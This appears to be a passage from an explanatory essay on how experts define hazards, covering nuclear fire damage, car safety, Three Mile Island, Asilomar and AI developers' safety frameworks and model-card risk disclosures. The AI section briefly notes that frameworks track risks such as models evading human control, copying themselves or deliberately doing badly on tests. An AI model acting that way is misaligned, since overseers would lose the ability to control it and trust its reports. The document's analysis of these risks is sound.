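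Brode also expressed the results as vulnerability numbers, which planners already used. Weick thinks this helped the work get further up the targeting community than earlier fire research had. Even so, the planners kept asking for more work. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research. Weick attributes the failure to budget cuts, staff rotation and the changing Soviet threat.

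Colley gave Eden two reasons for leaving fire out. One was that nobody could predict fire, which better research might have disproved. The other was that "fire is gravy", meaning that it only added to an attack that was already devastating enough, so nobody needed to measure it. Even a perfect model of fire would not have answered the second reason, because Colley was concerned with whether the attack would destroy its targets. Only someone with a different aim, such as reducing the number of weapons or civilian deaths, would have needed the model.

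Events did not force a change either. In a review of *Whole World on Fire*, Bakich observes that organizations are especially slow to change when the consequences of not changing are small or take time to appear. A bridge may fall if its designer overlooks the wind, but no nuclear war has exposed the planners' error. Burr reports that the Pentagon showed more interest in mass fire in the late 1990s, though the records of this remained classified. In 2006 Eden wrote that advocates of including fire in damage estimates had still not succeeded.

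### What the critics dispute

The physicist Peter Zimmerman attacked *Whole World on Fire* in a 2005 review. Experts had long known about fire, he wrote, and in 1950 the physicist Hans Bethe had published maps comparing the effects of small and very large weapons. But no reliable way to calculate the extent of mass fires appeared until the 1980s, he argued, and ordinary government inertia explained the rest.

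Bethe's maps show that ignorance of the basic effect did not cause the planners' omission, which makes it more puzzling. Eden helps explain it in CISAC's *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors*, where she argues that physicists' understanding is not enough until planners build it into the algorithms they use. A better objection is that reliable calculations arrived late, but that leaves open why they did. Eden quotes Brode as saying that planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958. Brode had an interest in the model's success, and we can't know what a larger budget for fire research would have achieved in the 1950s. Still, the model relied mainly on basic physics rather than new tests, so the 1963 ban on atmospheric testing can't be the main reason for the delay.

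Zimmerman also accused Eden of exaggerating fire by choosing a 100-kiloton explosion at ground level, which weakens the blast. Eden's example was actually the 300-kiloton burst at 1,500 feet, and Zimmerman apologized for the mistake in the *Physics Today* letters that July. But Zimmerman still thought the burst was too low for a fair comparison with Hiroshima. Under the cube-root rule, a weapon 20 times as powerful should explode about 2.7 times as high, at roughly 5,000 feet, for a comparable blast effect. Brode replied that a low burst was reasonable against the Pentagon, which has vital underground floors, but accepted that a higher one might damage ordinary buildings over a wider area.

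This dispute affects how large the fire damage appears relative to the blast damage in one example, but it does little to justify leaving fire out. Zimmerman's own rule of thumb is that blast dominates up to perhaps 100 kilotons and that larger weapons are mainly useful for starting fires, so by that rule planners left out the main effect of many of their warheads.

Zimmerman read Eden's book as alleging a conspiracy to hide the horror of nuclear war and buy more weapons. The magazine summary in *City on Fire* (Eden, 2004) could be read the same way, since it says that ignoring fire let planners "demand a far larger nuclear arsenal than necessary". Eden denies alleging a conspiracy and argues that organizational interests do not explain the omission. Lewis and Brode, who both worked inside the system, say there was no conspiracy.

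One letter suggests that interests played some part. In 1957 Captain John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a Pentagon study had found that lower-yield weapons could suffice if planners counted "bonus" effects beyond the primary damage. He said the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy. Morse did not mention fire specifically, and one letter cannot explain fifty years of planning. But Spinardi observes that vested interests form around an established method, so they could have helped to protect the blast tables even if the tables were originally a product of skill.

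Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, suggests that the planners may have found firestorms too horrible to contemplate, or feared that citizens who knew about them would oppose the nuclear build-up. Eden considered both possibilities and found no special sensitivity about fire among the military, and no fear that the details of the calculations would reach the public. She concedes that a study of senior Air Force officers might find more repugnance than she saw at lower levels.

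### Who can say what the planners should have seen?

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson objected that Eden had taken sides in a scientific dispute. Many sociologists of science explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, a rule called *symmetry*. On this view, a historian should not attribute Brode's belief that firestorms are predictable to its truth while blaming his opponents' belief on their institutions.

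Eden replies that her historical chapters follow the rule, because she traces both camps' views there to their disciplines and institutions. Brode's camp analysed a large burning area as a whole, while the opponents used something like a percolation model, in which fire passes from place to place. But Eden admits that she takes a side in the opening and closing chapters. She had planned to stay neutral until Brode and Postol persuaded her that, for powerful weapons used in or near cities, fire would usually reach further than blast and was about as predictable. She writes that their reasoning was physically straightforward and that their results fitted the historical data. The political scientist David Dessler also persuaded her that a scientific question can be settled while people still argue about it.

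Eden acknowledges the risk in treating the physics as settled when, politically, it was "far from closed", and accepts that Brode and Postol could turn out to be wrong. Spinardi, who admires the book, calls the empirical basis of Brode's model questionable and thinks the model's theoretical elegance won people over. Gusterson worried that the computer code behind it might contain adjustable fudge factors. Eden had not looked into this when she wrote the book, but her preliminary inquiries afterwards suggested that such factors matter less in studies of weapons' effects than in weapons design.

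Anyone who calls the planners' view distorted has to compare it with a better one, which also comes from people with a position. Brode, for example, had spent years building the fire model under government contract. If that model is badly wrong, Eden's book no longer shows that blast specialists made a large error. It would still show that they judged fire unpredictable after spending far less effort on predicting it than they had spent on blast. The planners could also have used a range to express their uncertainty about fire. That uncertainty did not justify leaving fire out, because a damage estimate that omits fire in effect assumes that it adds nothing.

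A comparison between countries would test whether precision bombing led the Americans to neglect fire, without settling the physics. If it did, British planners, who inherited a tradition of burning cities, should have paid fire more attention in their nuclear estimates. Gusterson asked for such comparisons. Eden had asked historians of the British programme and a few retired Russian generals about this, but she did no archival research in Britain, and the one promising Russian answer became unclear when she asked for details.

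## What did carmakers, reactor regulators and geneticists get wrong about their own hazards?

Carmakers, reactor regulators and geneticists knew their technologies well, but each group settled on a definition of the danger that left out something important. They had more chances than the nuclear planners to find out what they had missed. Road crashes killed tens of thousands of Americans every year, and anyone could examine the wrecks. By 1979 regulators had dozens of working reactors to learn from. The geneticists who met in 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, had themselves raised the alarm about their experiments.

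### Cars and the "nut behind the wheel"

Until the 1960s, Americans who worked on road safety concentrated on roads and drivers. Weingroff (2021) writes in *A Moment in Time*, a Federal Highway Administration history, that the car industry supported both efforts while making cars bigger, faster and more powerful. Safety campaigners often called the driver "the nut behind the wheel". The private National Safety Council used slogans and broadcasts to urge people to drive carefully. Ralph Nader, the lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, wrote that carmakers and insurers financed such groups because it was cheaper than building safer cars.

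Money was one reason for blaming drivers, but another was that police officers collected much of the information about crashes. Their job was to find out who had broken the law, and they often could, because many drivers who crash have been speeding, drinking or looking the wrong way.

Blaming the driver helped to explain why cars crashed, but not why the people inside them died. Nader described two collisions. First the car hits something, and then the occupants hit the inside of the car. How badly they are hurt depends largely on how abruptly they stop. If *v* is a person's speed and *d* is the distance over which the body comes to rest, the average deceleration is

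*a* = *v*² / 2*d*.

A driver who makes a mistake and crashes at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second) decelerates at about 180 times the acceleration of gravity if a rigid steering column stops their chest within 5 centimetres. With a seat belt and a front end that crumples, a driver who makes the same mistake might stop over 50 centimetres, at about 18 times gravity.

William Haddon, a public health doctor, turned this idea into a general theory of injury. He treated crash injuries as an epidemiologist treats malaria, with mechanical energy as the agent that does the harm and the car as its carrier. He later drew a grid with rows for the time before, during and after a crash, and columns for the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. Driver error occupies one of the nine cells, and others cover measures such as padded dashboards and fast ambulances.

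Much of the evidence for this view was old by the time the law changed. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body can withstand great force if the force is spread over enough time and area. Researchers at the federal Bureau of Public Roads also found that most accidents involved normally responsible drivers who were driving near the limits of their ability. In 1956 Ford sold a car with several safety features under the slogan "Lifeguard Design". Weingroff reports that when the model sold badly, the industry dropped safety from its advertising.

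So the carmakers had the data and the skill to see the problem. Self-interest is a better fit for their omission than for the nuclear planners', although executives may have sincerely believed that buyers did not want to pay for safety. If they were right, a company that acted alone would have lost sales, and only a rule for every manufacturer could have solved the problem.

Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. General Motors had hired a lawyer to investigate him, whose private detectives questioned Nader's friends and relatives about his private life. In March 1966 the company's president apologized at a televised Senate hearing, and the publicity made the book a bestseller. That September President Lyndon Johnson signed two laws. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which nobody had opposed in any recorded vote, led to federal standards for new cars. The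 Highway Safety Act set up a national framework for state safety programmes. Johnson put Haddon in charge of both federal programmes.

At the signing, Johnson admitted that nobody knew for certain whether faulty brakes, soft road shoulders, drunk drivers or deer caused the most accidents. Congress didn't need to know, because the "second line of defense" Nader had argued for was a car that would protect people whatever had caused the crash.

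The effect of the laws is harder to measure than their supporters sometimes suggest. Johnson warned that 100,000 people would die on the roads in 1975 unless the government acted, and the actual number was about 44,500. But his figure was a projection, and by 1975 an oil crisis and a lower national speed limit had also reduced deaths. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2019, but the rate had been falling for decades before the laws.

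In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared road deaths with the number earlier trends predicted and found no net benefit from car safety laws. He argued that drivers in safer cars took more risks and endangered pedestrians. The federal road safety agency later estimated that vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts. The estimate adds up the effects of each device, including some that manufacturers fitted before any rule required them, so not every life saved can be credited to the laws. Even so, a total that large is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding of roughly no benefit.

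Nader's main example held up less well than his general argument. *Unsafe at Any Speed* made the Chevrolet Corvair notorious for spinning out of control, but in 1972 the same federal agency reported that the car handled no worse than comparable models of its time.

The people who blamed drivers were right about alcohol. Haddon himself helped run a study in New York City that compared drivers killed in crashes with drivers who passed the same places at the same time of day, and found much more alcohol in those who had died. In the early 1960s, Robert Borkenstein compared thousands of drivers in a similar way in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.10 percent were about six times as likely to crash as sober drivers, and those at 0.15 percent were about 25 times as likely.

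Measures aimed at drivers also appear to have worked. In 1982, crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level over 0.08 percent killed about 21,000 Americans, almost half of all road deaths. By 2014, after stricter laws, a higher drinking age and long public campaigns, such crashes killed about 10,000, less than a third of the total. Safer cars cannot easily explain the falling share, because they protect people in sober crashes too.

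Even seat belts protected only the people who wore them. In the early 1980s most Americans did not wear the belts that carmakers had to fit, and use rose steeply only after states began to require people to wear them. Leonard Evans, a physicist who spent decades in General Motors' research laboratories, later argued that American policy had focused so heavily on vehicles that it neglected drivers, causing 20,000 additional deaths a year. His career at General Motors is a reason to check that number, but the complaint is plausible, since Haddon's allies could overlook a cell of the grid as easily as anyone else. The National Academies similarly wrote that no single countermeasure could eliminate highway injuries.

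### Reactors and the large pipe

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it in 1975. The AEC required designers to plan for *design-basis accidents*, failures that engineers considered credible and that a plant had to withstand. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history (Bartel 2016), describes the ultimate example as a large loss of the water that cools the reactor, as when a big pipe breaks. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that a 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory study estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage from such an accident if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed.

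A small reactor leak can last for hours, which gives the operators time to fix it or make it worse. A large break drains the reactor so fast that the equipment has to respond automatically. Engineers could reasonably assume that equipment able to handle the largest leak would also handle smaller ones, but regulators had paid much less attention to what the operators would see and do.

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but radioactive decay continued to heat the fuel. Rising pressure opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose water.

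A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Backup pumps should have been feeding the steam generators, but someone had left valves shut on those lines, and the operators took eight minutes to discover this.

The operators also misjudged how much water was left in the reactor. It had no water-level gauge, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer. Water escaping through the top of the pressurizer lowered the pressure, which made water boil in the rest of the system, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The gauge therefore read high even though the reactor was running low on water. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

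Soon after 5 a.m., the steam made the main cooling pumps shake, and the operators started to shut them down. They did not block the leak until more than two hours after it began. About half the core melted, but little radiation reached the public.

People inside the industry had described parts of this accident years earlier. In 1953 the head of statistics for General Electric at Hanford, a weapons site, wrote a memo about disasters caused by a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. The company tried to calculate the probability of such disasters but gave up. Bartel notes that neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

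The AEC returned to the problem in 1972, recruiting MIT professor Norman Rasmussen to lead a much larger analysis based on fault trees. His team found that small leaks mattered more than people had thought and large leaks less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits the analysis with identifying small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk.

The summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. In 1978, a review committee led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the study's methods but objected to the summary's optimism and to the treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error. Slovic and colleagues quote the committee as concluding that the study understated its margins of error by an unknown amount.

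In January 1979, two months before the accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The *New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study itself. One official remembered a "chilling effect" on staff who used the study's methods. People who trusted the summary could miss the study's warning about small leaks, and so could people who dismissed the study because of the summary.

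The study had examined only two reactors, neither of Three Mile Island's design, so it did not predict that particular accident. A much closer precedent occurred on September 24, 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later would. But the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, an operator noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the fuel was undamaged.

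Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to his managers in February 1978 that the operators' mistake at Davis-Besse could uncover the core if it were repeated at higher power. He asked the company to send operators new instructions, but it had sent none by the time of the Three Mile Island accident 13 months later. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had pursued the Davis-Besse event for more than a year, got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident.

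The regulators therefore did not lack data. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's audit office reviewed eight investigations, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but considered most of them unimportant. The focus on large pipes is better explained by the habits of engineers who designed for the worst case and trusted equipment to deal with it than by self-interest. The AEC did promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and in the 1960s it chose not to publish an updated study with even worse casualty figures, partly because of how the public might react. But an agency that only wanted to reassure people would hardly have built its rules around the most frightening accident.

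After the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of 12 people, including a trade union president and a woman who lived near the plant. Its chair, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, Kemeny (1979) described the group as one of the most diverse he had ever worked with.

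The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island attributed the accident to human, institutional and mechanical failures. Equipment faults started it and helped confuse the operators, who were poorly trained and whose decisions turned a minor incident into a major one. The commission also blamed the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for being preoccupied with large pipe breaks and with equipment, and for assuming that reactors were safe enough. It criticized Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, for failing to pass on the lesson of an earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant. Above all, it wanted the NRC's attitudes to change.

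Utilities then spent far more on training operators with simulators, and regulators slowly returned to the kind of risk assessment that Rasmussen had used. Haddon had corrected road safety experts' habit of studying drivers and neglecting cars. Reactor experts had made the opposite mistake by studying the equipment and neglecting its operators, so a general rule to look for a technical fault behind human error would have helped only the road safety experts.

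### Recombinant DNA and the escaped microbe

The geneticists voluntarily admitted that their work might be dangerous. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that could cause tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague objected, and Berg dropped the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists to pause two kinds of work with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different sources. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes they did not already have, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy.

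About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. The organizers defined the danger as an accident in which a new organism infected a researcher or escaped from a laboratory. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes the two principles the conference adopted: every experiment should include containment in its design, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Scientists would use four levels of physical protection, along with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

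The participants could do something about this danger because they controlled their own laboratories, while they had no power over foreign armies or the future of human heredity. But they were less expert in infection than one might assume. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that biochemists did much of this research and had less experience with biological hazards than microbiologists did.

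The organizers of Asilomar knew they were leaving out ethics and biological warfare. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people had argued until midnight about the ethics of genetic engineering, though Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. At Asilomar, the organizer David Baltimore told participants that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that one of the conference's working groups had written that the greatest hazard might come from military uses, and had asked for a treaty to ban them. The organizers left this out of the statement they put to a vote. The final text said only that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

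Critics object to the guest list as well as the agenda. Berg appears to have chosen most of the participants himself. Matthew Meselson of Harvard University did not attend, although he knew bacterial genetics and had helped persuade President Richard Nixon to end the US biological weapons programme. Nobody attended from Science for the People, a left-wing group opposed to genetic engineering. One of its members told an interviewer that a single left-wing participant among 150 people would have been "a set-up". The conference also set aside the question of who would profit from the technology, although Berg already knew of efforts to patent it.

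Weapons were the most serious omission. Cobb reports that the Soviet Union had started a programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA before the conference met. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Making that anthrax didn't require genetic engineering, but the accident shows that the separation between laboratory escapes and weapons was artificial.

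Governments had already agreed on a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came into force a month after Asilomar. The organizers set weapons aside without checking who was dealing with them. Baltimore apparently did not know that the treaty covered new kinds of weapon until an official at the US arms control agency telephoned him after the conference. Leaving weapons to the diplomats would have been sensible if the organizers had done so because of the treaty. But a stronger statement would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, which continued in violation of the treaty.

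Defenders reply that a narrow definition made agreement possible. Scientists could hope to work out which containment would make an experiment acceptably safe, and research could not resume until they did. A wider agenda might have produced no agreement. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, opposed any declaration, and Baltimore said that some participants saw a ban on certain experiments as a violation of free inquiry. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) calls the result a remarkable success. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and even private companies that were not bound by them complied.

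The guidelines also helped scientists find out how dangerous the work was. *Trust in Science* describes their dilemma of being unable to measure the risks of recombinant organisms without making the organisms. Strict containment let them begin. In one set of experiments in the late 1970s, researchers gave mice *E. coli* carrying DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, and the bacteria almost never infected them. As such evidence accumulated, officials relaxed the rules. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that the fears at Asilomar were greatly overstated.

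That conclusion supports the procedure more than it supports the original definition. The geneticists overestimated the hazard they chose to name and took a more serious one off the agenda. Slovic and colleagues report that leaders in the field soon wished they had never drawn attention to such remote risks, and Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes Watson calling the pause "a silly emotional response".

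The narrow definition also failed to keep wider questions out of the debate for long. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, many people already saw recombinant DNA as a step towards engineering human beings. Within two years legislators wanted to control the research and activists wanted to ban it. The defenders' argument justifies dealing with laboratory safety first, but the organizers could still have listed the other dangers in their final statement and asked governments to address them.

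### Hindsight and the hazards that insiders got right

Memos like Dunn's look like obvious warnings to anyone who knows what happened next. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He gave different groups different endings, only one of which was true. People rated the ending they had read as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They also gave more weight to the facts that seemed to lead to that ending.

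Counting only warnings that someone wrote down before the outcome partly guards against hindsight bias. All three cases pass this test, because Nader and Moynihan published articles on car design in 1959, Dunn wrote his memo in 1978, and the Asilomar working group wrote down its concern about weapons before the conference began. But a written warning shows only that people could have known about a danger, and they may have had good reasons at the time to rank it below others.

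Judging those reasons requires knowing how many similar warnings came to nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reactor engineers wrote 500 warning memos in a year, and two of the memos described faults that later caused accidents. To a manager who had to deal with all 500, those two would have looked much like the rest. A historian who starts from the accidents will find those two and may wonder how any manager could have ignored them.

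The choice of cases creates a similar problem. Writers return to cars, Three Mile Island and Asilomar because the experts' definitions of the hazards failed in instructive ways. Hazards that experts define correctly and prevent rarely become famous cases, because there is no disaster to investigate. These three failures illustrate how a definition can go wrong, but we can't tell from them how often this happens or whether outsiders would have done better on average.

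Reactor analysts did define at least one major hazard well. In a *station blackout*, a plant loses both its outside electricity supply and its emergency generators, which stops most of the pumps that cool the fuel. Regulators already required designers to plan for the loss of outside power. In 1975, Rasmussen's team went further and identified station blackout as an important route to a meltdown. The team used fault trees, which required them to consider what would happen if the emergency generators failed too.

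The NRC issued a rule on station blackout in 1988. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, a tsunami flooded most of its generators, and three reactors melted down. The team had understood 36 years earlier how a loss of power could lead to a meltdown. Regulators were worse at judging how long a blackout might last. The American rule typically had plants prepare for four or eight hours without power, but parts of Fukushima went without it for more than a week.

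## What do AI developers name as risks, and what do they leave out?

Most leading AI developers describe the dangers of their own models in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised to publish one but had not done so by the time of the study. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, chosen mainly from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Most don't explain why they left anything out.

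### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI and Meta are unusual in publishing criteria for including a risk. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported. OpenAI tracks three categories on this basis: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the research that produces better models. It lists other dangers for further research, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on a test.

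Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 revision, explaining in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that other company policies would handle it. But Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not explain how the excluded categories fail its criteria. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company thought persuasion was too mild, too gradual or too hard to measure.

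OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives a more specific reason. It argues that the best defence against many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, is to monitor how people use a model after release rather than to test it beforehand. This is plausible, because a laboratory test can measure how convincing a model's leaflet is, but a campaign's effect also depends on how many fake accounts spread the leaflet and who reads it. However, the argument is about where to control the risk and does not show that the risk is small.

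OpenAI includes manipulation in this legally required framework but says very little about it. It describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and estimates the probability and severity of harm, but it gives no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". A legal duty can evidently lead a company to name a risk before it has worked out how to measure it.

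Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four risk areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, as well as models that might use reasoning to evade human control. Google DeepMind includes a risk by defining a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Some of these levels became vaguer between versions. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates".

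Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for models that can do AI research themselves, and required stronger safeguards for models that reached them. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a second document, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it published in December 2025. In February 2026 it released version 3 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dropped the company's promise to pause development unilaterally. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, includes conditions for halting development among the features it identifies across companies. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its change at length, which other companies had not done when they weakened a commitment.

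OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but it continued to use the 2025 risk categories. Its *Path to Astra*, published that September, applied the existing thresholds to the Astra model and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, had warned that the 2025 text did not specify how the company would respond to Critical capabilities. A company can therefore name a risk and set a threshold for it without deciding in advance what to do when a model reaches that threshold.

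### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it makes decisions about them. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent, if the framework didn't mention the practice, to 100 percent, if it met the highest possible standard.

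Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54 percent. The novelty of AI therefore can't fully explain the low scores, because other developers had already written better commitments.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that adversarial testing might reveal new dangers, and NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks". None of them described a process for finding new categories of danger. This gap matters more than the omission of a single hazard would, because people who work from an incomplete list tend to neglect whatever is missing, as the fault-tree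 experiments showed.

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did better on this point. It included a team effort to identify new categories of risk and said that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI was evidently aware of the problem in 2023, so ignorance doesn't explain the later omission.

The zeros apply to a narrow criterion, however. Under a separate heading for monitoring after release, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75 percent for its plans to add newly discovered dangers to its risk assessments. But Meta's process starts only when a model can enable a complete threat scenario, which could be late. OpenAI has since published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026), which set out how the company would track and disclose unexpected behaviour by its models and came with six reports from the previous six months. The framework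 should help with new ways for a model to misbehave, but it is less likely to catch harms from a model that behaves as its developers intended.

The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. A company would score badly if it had strong practices but didn't document them, and would score well for detailed promises even if it broke them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment existed without judging its quality, so a company could earn points for a threshold set so high that no model would reach it until it was too late.

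The scorers have a position as well. They took their criteria from a framework for managing AI risk that SaferAI researchers had helped to write, and people trained in risk management will naturally notice missing risk officers and audits. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so others can check them. Still, their ranking depends heavily on the criteria. It put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The finding on unknown risks is more reliable because it mostly records that the relevant text is missing.

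### What developers write on model cards

Frontier developers are a small part of the industry. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of models from companies, universities and hobbyists. Many have a *model card*, a page where the developer describes what the model does and where it may fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024 and extracted the risks that developers mentioned.

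Most developers mentioned no risks. About 64,000 cards had a section related to risk, but on almost 53,000 of these the developer had left the standard template unchanged. Only 9,668 cards, or 2 percent of the total, contained anything substantive about risk, and nearly three-quarters of those repeated the text of another card. The remaining 37,401 mentions of risk therefore come from text that a few thousand people wrote and many others copied.

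Rao and colleagues compared these mentions with two other sources. The MIT Risk Repository contains 967 risks from 43 frameworks, most of them academic. The AI Incident Database held 869 incidents in January 2025. An *incident database* is a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The table shows what percentage of each source falls into each category. The researchers' figure in the first row is the percentage left over after the other categories.

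| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and system failures | 81 | about 40 | 51 |
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |

Developers wrote mostly about problems they could see while building and testing a model. Bias and toxic content made up 44 percent of their mentions, and failures of the system itself another 37 percent. Some warnings were very specific, such as one that a model could not handle texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The same two categories account for just over half of recorded incidents.

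The gap between the risks developers mention and the incidents on record is widest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15 percent of incidents, nearly four times the share of developers' mentions that concern malicious use of any kind. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. The developer of a text-to-video model had listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", but the model card didn't mention who might want a realistic face or what they would do with it. The developer had the relevant fact about its model but lacked knowledge of fraud, or perhaps didn't see fraud as its concern.

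Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers overlook malicious use too, but the evidence for this is weaker. Malicious use makes up 17 percent of the researchers' risks and 22 percent of the incidents. Staff of the MIT repository sorted the researchers' risks by hand, while Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the incidents. When they tested GPT-4o on the repository, it agreed with the human labels 83 percent of the time, and its most common mistake was to put a risk under malicious use when people had filed it elsewhere. The same mistake among the incidents could explain part of the five-point gap, but it could not explain the 18-point gap between developers and the incident record. Researchers do seem to overlook misinformation, which makes up 6 percent of their risks and 13 percent of the incidents.

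Developers' attention may be shifting. Between the cards available in 2022 and those available in 2024, malicious use roughly quadrupled as a share of the risks in the catalogue, and privacy and security rose sixfold, though both started very low. Over the same period, the share of cards with any section on risk fell from 17 to 14 percent, possibly because people who adapt an existing model assume its original developer has covered the risks.

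### What reaches an incident database

The incident column isn't a neutral standard for judging the other two, because incident records also depend on who collects them and how. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors who submit reports, nearly all from the media, and on volunteers who edit them. Its 869 incidents came from 4,406 media reports. Before a harm can appear there, somebody has to notice it, connect it to AI and interest a journalist.

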